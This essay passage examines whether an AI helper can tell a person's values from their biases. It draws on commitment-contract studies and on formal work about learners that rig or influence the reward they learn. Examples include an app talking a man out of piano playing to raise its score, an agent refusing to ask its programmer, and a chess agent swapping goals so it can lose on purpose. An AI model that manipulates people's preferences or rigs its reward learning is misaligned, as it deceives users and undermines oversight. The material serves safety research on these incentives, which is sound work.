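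Trusting only people who took the contract for more visits and refused its opposite does not seem to avoid the problem. Carrera and colleagues separately measured how much members wanted to change their behaviour, and this group wanted it no more than others did. The measure compares what people would pay for an incentive with what they expect to earn from it. With a reward of $1 a visit, members expected to go 12.92 times on average, so the reward should have been worth about $12.92 to them. They valued it at $18.30, which suggests that they also valued being encouraged to go more often. The appeal of this first dollar might itself reflect social pressure, so the researchers also made an estimate that leaves it out, in which members valued each extra future visit at $1.78.

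So the group as a whole does seem to have a real wish to exercise more. Errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a third of the individual estimates were negative, which taken literally would mean that those members wanted to exercise less. A helper serving one person can't average over a thousand gym members, so it would need to watch that person choose many times.

The experiment also undermines the link between awareness and self-binding in Armstrong's example. Carrera and colleagues showed some members their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members lowered their forecasts and put more value on a push to exercise, but were less likely to take a contract for more visits, probably because they were less confident of reaching the target. Armstrong's agent can block the number without losing anything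 or risking failure. A gym contract only adds a penalty for missing the target, and 35% of those who took one missed it.

A change in behaviour doesn't show that someone wanted to change. In the last round of the experiment, the researchers gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random. It raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who had chosen it and 4.0 among those who hadn't.

These results come from one gym with well-educated members and $80 of the researchers' money. People may choose more carefully when more is at stake or they have had practice. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which the workers who chose commitments tended to be those with signs of inconsistent impatience, but only after they had used the contracts repeatedly. Of the 33 studies of commitment contracts that Carrera and colleagues reviewed,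 only 17 mentioned explanations such as confusion or social pressure.

### Which self holds the value

Even if a helper could rule out noise, pressure and demanding relatives, self-binding would show only that a person wants now to prevent something they expect to want later. It would not show which want is the value.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about this problem in the early 1980s under the name of self-command. He described people as if they had two selves that took turns in charge and used tactics against each other. In one of his examples, a woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth even if she later begs for it. When she does beg for it, the doctor has to decide which request to respect, and the order of the requests doesn't settle that. She could think calmly before labour about the kind of birth she wanted, but if this is her first child, she didn't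 know how much labour hurts until it began.

An earlier self can restrict what a later one can do, but the later self can't go back and stop the earlier one from doing so. A helper that counts self-binding as opposition to a drive will therefore collect much more evidence for plans than for the impulses that disrupt them, even when the impulses are sensible.

The earlier self can also be the mistaken one. Imagine a woman with anorexia who asks her flatmate to lock the food away because she expects to be hungry later and wants to stop herself eating. She knows about her hunger, correctly predicts how it will affect her, and acts against it. By the reasoning in Armstrong's example, her hunger is a bias, and a helper should keep the key from her.

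Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, although her choice has the same structure as a smoker's choice to have a flatmate hide his cigarettes. The two cases seem different because of what people already believe about food, tobacco and illness. Armstrong could reply that his later research agenda corrects false beliefs. If she restricts her eating because she wrongly thinks she is overweight, a helper could discount her plan to do so. But some people with anorexia know that they are dangerously thin and still want to restrict what they eat. Armstrong could also exclude judgements made while starving, as he excludes those made under the influence of drugs. Either reply may protect her, but both rely on something other than self-binding to determine which drive is the value.

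Economists who calculate whether commitments make people better off also have to choose which self's preferences to count. Carrera and colleagues judge the gym contracts by members' long-run preferences, a standard they describe as common but controversial. Even by this standard, which favours the self that signed the contract, members who took the 12-visit contract were worse off by an average of $18.69.

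### People who do not bind themselves

Most people with self-control problems seem to buy no commitment when they have the chance. A helper who treated binding oneself as the mark of a bias might therefore wrongly conclude that people who refuse to do so are content with their drives. In the Philippine experiment, 31% of the women in the analysis opened an account. Even if the rate was 16 points higher among women with signs of present bias, more than half of them would have declined.

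Some people decline to bind themselves because, like the naive agent who expects to walk past the doughnut shop, they don't foresee the temptation. Others foresee it but have good reason to refuse. Suppose a woman plans 20 morning swims and would attend 10 anyway. She would miss three out of laziness and seven because she or her child was ill. A fine of $5 for each missed swim might get her to attend the three, and if each is worth $6 to her after the effort of getting up, she gains $18. But she would also pay $35 in fines for the seven she couldn't attend. She should refuse the contract, even though she has a problem with laziness.

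The gym data suggest that many people are in this position. In Carrera and colleagues' fitted model, the average member acts as though delayed benefits were worth 55% of their full value, but believes the figure is 84%. In a simple version of the model, nobody who believes it is 80% or more wants any such contract if the burden of exercising outweighs its benefits on at least a fifth of days. The average member could therefore have a serious self-control problem and still not want a contract.

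People who do commit may understand themselves only partly. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered low-income people a savings account and let them choose their own payment plan and penalty for missing payments. The account raised savings considerably on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. An earlier version of *When Commitment Fails* suggests that people who fully understand their inconsistency are more cautious about committing, but better at choosing a commitment that works.

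Some people decline to bind themselves because they like the drive, as Carl likes stopping for doughnuts without planning his lunch. Refusing a costly contract doesn't distinguish them from the swimmer. Refusing a free and reliable device would be better evidence that they like the drive, if they knew how it affected them.

### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

Self-binding is more informative when a person understands how the drive affects her behaviour. A helper can test this by asking her to forecast what she will do and comparing the forecast with what happens. Without any reward, gym members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times, so many of them were choosing contracts based on a forecast that was much too high. Someone who predicts her own behaviour accurately and still binds herself is at least responding to the drive she actually has.

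The commitment should also be stable. A helper could test this by repeating the offer on different days, when the person is in different moods, and by sometimes offering the opposite restriction. Someone who asks for a limit on Instagram both after a wasted evening and during a pleasant one, and never accepts a contract to use it more, probably isn't choosing at random. The savings accounts give only limited evidence of stability. Clients renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date within a year, and some with large balances gave up a higher interest rate to do so. But half of all the accounts held only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos, about $2, and renewing one of those may not show much conviction.

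A helper should also find out whether the person regrets the restriction, both while it applies and afterwards. A waiting period, like those in the phone experiment, is one possible way to do this. If someone waits 20 minutes to override a limit and still wants to override it, the drive is more than a passing urge, and the limit may have been the mistake.

Lack of regret is harder to interpret, because a restriction can weaken the drive it restricts. Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks, and the participants still used it less after the payments stopped. Someone who has lost the habit may not miss an app, even if using it had been a real pleasure. Their contentment gives a helper some reassurance that they can live happily without the app, but it doesn't show that their earlier enjoyment was a bias.

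These tests would exclude many errors and passing moods, but the woman with anorexia might pass them all. She may predict her hunger correctly, ask for the lock every day for years, and feel relief each time it stops her eating. A helper would have to look at what else she wants, such as to see the friends she no longer meets for dinner and to finish the degree she is now too weak to complete, and notice that she would be better able to do these things if the lock didn't stop her eating. If she recovers, she may come to regret the lock. But treatment will have changed how she sees herself by then, so a helper that arranged the treatment would have helped cause the regret that seems to show it was right.

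## Whether the learner can change the self-model it learns from

A helper that arranges treatment for anorexia changes how the patient sees herself, and few people would object. Influence over a person's self-model is more worrying when the helper's success is measured by that self-model, because changing it may be the easiest way to succeed.

Suppose an app plans a retired man's evenings. He likes watching films and playing the piano, on alternate evenings, and thinks he really wants both. The app gets a reward of 10 for finding him a film on a film evening and 4 for finding him a duet partner on a piano evening, because good films are easier to find than good violinists. Over ten evenings, starting with a piano evening, its total reward is 5 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 70.

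Suppose instead that the app spends the first evening telling the man that he plays the piano only because his mother shamed him into practising, and he comes to see his urge to play as a bias. From then on he wants a film every evening, so the app scores 0 on the first evening and 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Under his old self-model, the same ten evenings score only 50, because a film on a piano evening scores 0.

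By Armstrong's definition, the app is now serving the man's true reward. It may not have lied, since his mother may well have shamed him. But its reason for raising the subject does not depend on whether the story is true. If violinists had been easier to find than films, the app would have had a reason to persuade him that his love of films was the bias.

### A learner that would rather not ask

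Armstrong described this kind of incentive in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), three years before he proposed the self-model definition. The paper uses an example based on Eddie Izzard's comedy sketch "Cake or Death". An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first.

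If the agent doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it values at ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, asking should be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks. A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, so it values asking at only 1 and doesn't ask.

Even a well-designed agent may refuse to ask the programmer a question if it can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask, remains formally undecided, and kills three people.

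Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. For any action *a* and any candidate set of values *u*,

expected probability that *u* is correct after *a* = present probability that *u* is correct.

An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already believe that "cake" is the right answer. The rule allows the agent to learn, since a probability of one half can move to 0 or 1, as long as the agent can't predict which. The piano app breaks the rule because it can choose to move the probability that piano playing is a value from 1 to 0.

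The rule has a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder one, but doesn't yet know which is which. Someone reliable offers to tell it that the right option is the harder one. Hearing this would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it refuses to listen, even though cake and death would each still have a one-half probability of being right. Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the rule to hold conditional on any fact. He concedes that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the stricter rule may be too strong to be useful.

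His alternative is to compensate the agent so that it is indifferent to a change in its values. When the agent switches from values *u* to values *v*, its score becomes

*v* − (expected *v* given the switch) + (expected *u* if something had blocked the switch).

If the piano app starts the conversation, it can expect 90 by the new values. The formula subtracts that 90 and adds the 66 that the app could still have earned by the old values in the remaining nine evenings. The result is 66, which is less than the 70 the app gets by planning the evenings as he wants, so it has no reason to start the conversation.

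But an indifferent app also has no reason to ask the man anything, or to maintain the settings page where he could correct it. Armstrong adds that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain according to its present values.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these worries into two formal properties. They study a learner that pursues its reward function while still learning what that function is. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given the learner's whole history of actions and observations.

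Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for being one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for being one.

A learning process is riggable if the learner's choice of policy changes the reward function it expects to end up with on average. It is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the sum

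Σ P(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. Here *h* is a complete history and *e*(*h*) is the average of the possible reward functions after that history. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing whom to ask means choosing the answer.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control fix the reward function, or at least its odds, and the learner can only discover those facts:

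P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where *R* is a reward function and μ is a way the environment might be. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either of them reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because looking for a fact doesn't change what the fact is on average. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The process is unriggable, because the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.

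Unriggable processes can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it will want its opponent to win. Each reward function still has an equal chance of being chosen, so the average is unchanged, but the agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

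Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after each history, and therefore the same best behaviour. This result is only partly reassuring because the counterpart may involve strange reward functions. In one construction for the two independent parents, the correct reward function for a child whose parents would both answer "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. According to the post *reward function learning the value function*, being unriggable is still enough for many of the desirable properties.

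Riggable processes are worse, because a learner may accept a guaranteed loss to get the reward function it prefers. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whatever the child's career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it gets by asking the father. Yet asking the mother scores lower than asking the father under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions.

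### Asking what would have happened

The paper's main remedy is to define the reward by a counterfactual. If an agent is told to pursue whatever someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it will write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue what that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

The researchers compared ordinary and counterfactual learners in a small simulated grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in another. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

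| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
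| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the learner already knows what the parents would say. In the first row, the ordinary learner makes a pointless trip to get the answer it wants on record, and in the second it avoids an answer it wouldn't like.

Under the counterfactual rule, the app would serve the drives the piano player would have regarded as values if it had never spoken to him. It would then gain nothing from the story about his mother. But it would have to estimate a history that never happened and disregard anything true that it helped him discover. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to avoid rigging therefore have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

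### Opinions that depend on the telling

A person may not yet have an opinion for the counterfactual to recover. The bacon lover's view of liposuction, for instance, depends on whether the first description he hears starts with "lazy people can cheat by" or "efficient people can optimise by".

With the earlier weights of 40 for bacon and 60 for slimness, liposuction scores 100 because it gives him both in full. If the "lazy" description gives him an objection with a weight of 50, liposuction scores only 50, and the best option is bacon at weekends, which scores 74. A machine that chooses its words to maximize the score will therefore use the "efficient" description instead of the "lazy" one.

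Armstrong's ban on undue influence doesn't determine the wording, because every description needs a starting point and it is unclear which one is neutral. Giving the two descriptions equal weight halves the objection to 25, so liposuction beats weekend bacon by 75 to 74. Giving the "lazy" description slightly more weight would reverse the result.

Some people's opinions also change when they hear the machine's conclusion, for example because they object on principle to being told what they want. If the machine tells such a woman that she values her career above her garden, she will decide that the garden matters more, and if it tells her the opposite, she will choose her career. If her self-model really changes each time, no answer can be right once she has heard it. The machine could keep its answer secret, but then she couldn't correct it. It could also use her defiance to get her to adopt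 an answer, by announcing the opposite.

A different problem arises if the person wants to agree with the machine. The machine that sets a weight at 5 because it expects either 0 or 10 then has a reason to steer the person towards 5. If it succeeded, the forecast would match the person's opinion perfectly in any later check. Armstrong notes that such steering may not always be possible, and that the person might find it dubious.

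### Choosing which self to serve

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change. At each step, the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the AI's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person may score the same event differently in different states. The AI's actions can change both the world and θ.

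In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He is against this now, so he gives the first exposure a score of −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later one a score of 100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the plan counts as worthwhile from the third exposure onwards, when the total becomes positive. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, a situation the paper calls normative ambiguity.

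Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. A man who dreads the opera and comes to love it might have exactly the same scores as Bob, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish manipulation from education.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table also shows how each one applies to the piano player, assuming his views would stay the same if the app left him alone.

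| Objective | Whose view scores each evening | What the app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His on that evening | Talks him out of the piano | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His at the end | Talks him out of the piano | Ignores all his earlier views |
| Initial reward | His at the start | Keeps to his plan | Locks in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The views he would have had without the app | Keeps to his plan | Can't help him improve on those views |
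| Constrained real-time reward | His on that evening, but the app may not alter how his views develop | Keeps to his plan | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | His on that evening, with no planning ahead | Keeps to his plan | Less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One view the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Needs a normative assumption |
| ParetoUD | Every view he could come to hold | Keeps to his plan, or shows films every evening | Often allows only inaction |

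Existing systems resemble several of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, which helps explain why such models flatter users. Carroll et al. class Evans et al.'s method of correcting for biases as privileged reward, because its designers decide which view counts.

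Shortening the planning horizon removes slow forms of influence but not quick ones. Clickbait gets a click immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may not.

ParetoUD is the paper's most cautious proposal. It requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have, and it rejects a policy if another scores higher by one of those functions and no lower by any other. In Bob's case only inaction passes. The piano player's case shows a different weakness, because the test allows both showing him films every evening and keeping to his plan. Showing films scores 50 by his present view and 100 by the view he would have after the conversation, keeping to his plan scores 70 and 50, and doing nothing scores 0 by both. The test rules out the conversation,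 but only because it takes up an evening when the app could have shown a film.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of the best policy when preferences can change. They are cautiously hopeful that acceptable trade-offs exist, because people manage to help one another without a theory of changing selves.

### Conversations that shift preferences

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can change what people say they want, even when nobody designed the conversation to do that. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. A control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead.

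After the conversation, participants gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones than the control group did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mostly from values such as personal success. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict who shifted, so asking people whether they trust a system would be a poor way to detect its influence.

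A shift this brief would matter little to a helper that asked about a person's values on many days, but it could mislead one that asked at the end of its own conversation with them. Other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

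In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them to one at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had preferred a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

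Some of this may be ordinary learning. Someone who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it helpful has a good reason to change their mind. But only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's, so the others moved towards the AI without having found it better. A company that judged its chatbot by how many users preferred it would see the same improvement whether or not those users had a good reason to change their minds.

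*AI and My Values* (2026) comes closest to addressing the self-model. Participants read an AI's account of their values, based on their chats, and some noticed habits that they then wanted to change. They had used the AI's description as evidence about themselves. That may have been good for them, but a description that left out a habit they treasured, or made it sound childish, could also change how they saw themselves.

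A system can influence people without conversing with them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some studies have found that AI influence lasts, but that researchers know little about its effects in realistic conditions, partly because testing manipulation on people raises ethical problems.

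None of these experiments measured whether people reclassified a drive from a value to a bias, and none rewarded the AI for getting them to do so. They show that self-reports can change, but not how much an AI could change them if it were trained to.

### Freezing the self-model or discounting influence

One answer is to read the person's self-model early and serve that version from then on. This protects the piano player, under whose original view the app scores 70 for respecting his plan and 50 for the conversation. But it would also hold people to views they have since outgrown for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them.

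Freezing doesn't even guarantee that the helper will leave the person alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. A helper serving his frozen ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although he is miserable and wants to stop. The date of the freeze matters too, because if somebody else has already talked the piano player out of his music, freezing preserves the change that person made.

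The other answer is to give less weight to opinions formed under the helper's influence. But discounting all such opinions would throw away some of the best evidence about a person's biases, such as how they respond when the helper tells them about a drive. That response is valuable because it is a reaction to the helper's information.

A discount also gives the helper a new way to cheat. If the app would rather not arrange duets, it could praise the piano every morning until the man's fondness for it counted as a product of influence. The rule would then discount that fondness, and the app could go back to films.

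The rule therefore has to separate information from pressure, and the self-model may help a little. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions explicitly evaluate changes to those functions. The man could say in advance that he would welcome a piece of music that altered his taste, but not a campaign to put him off playing. However, that preference can change too, and a helper that can persuade him to give up the piano might also persuade him to stop objecting to such persuasion.

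A designer could at least remove the app's stake in the answer by having a separate system discuss the man's motives with him and receive the same reward whatever he decides. The designer could also swap the 10 and the 4 to check whether the story about his mother still comes up. Separation makes it harder to learn on the job, and it removes only the motive for influence. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment made people care more about personal success even though nobody rewarded the chatbots for doing so.
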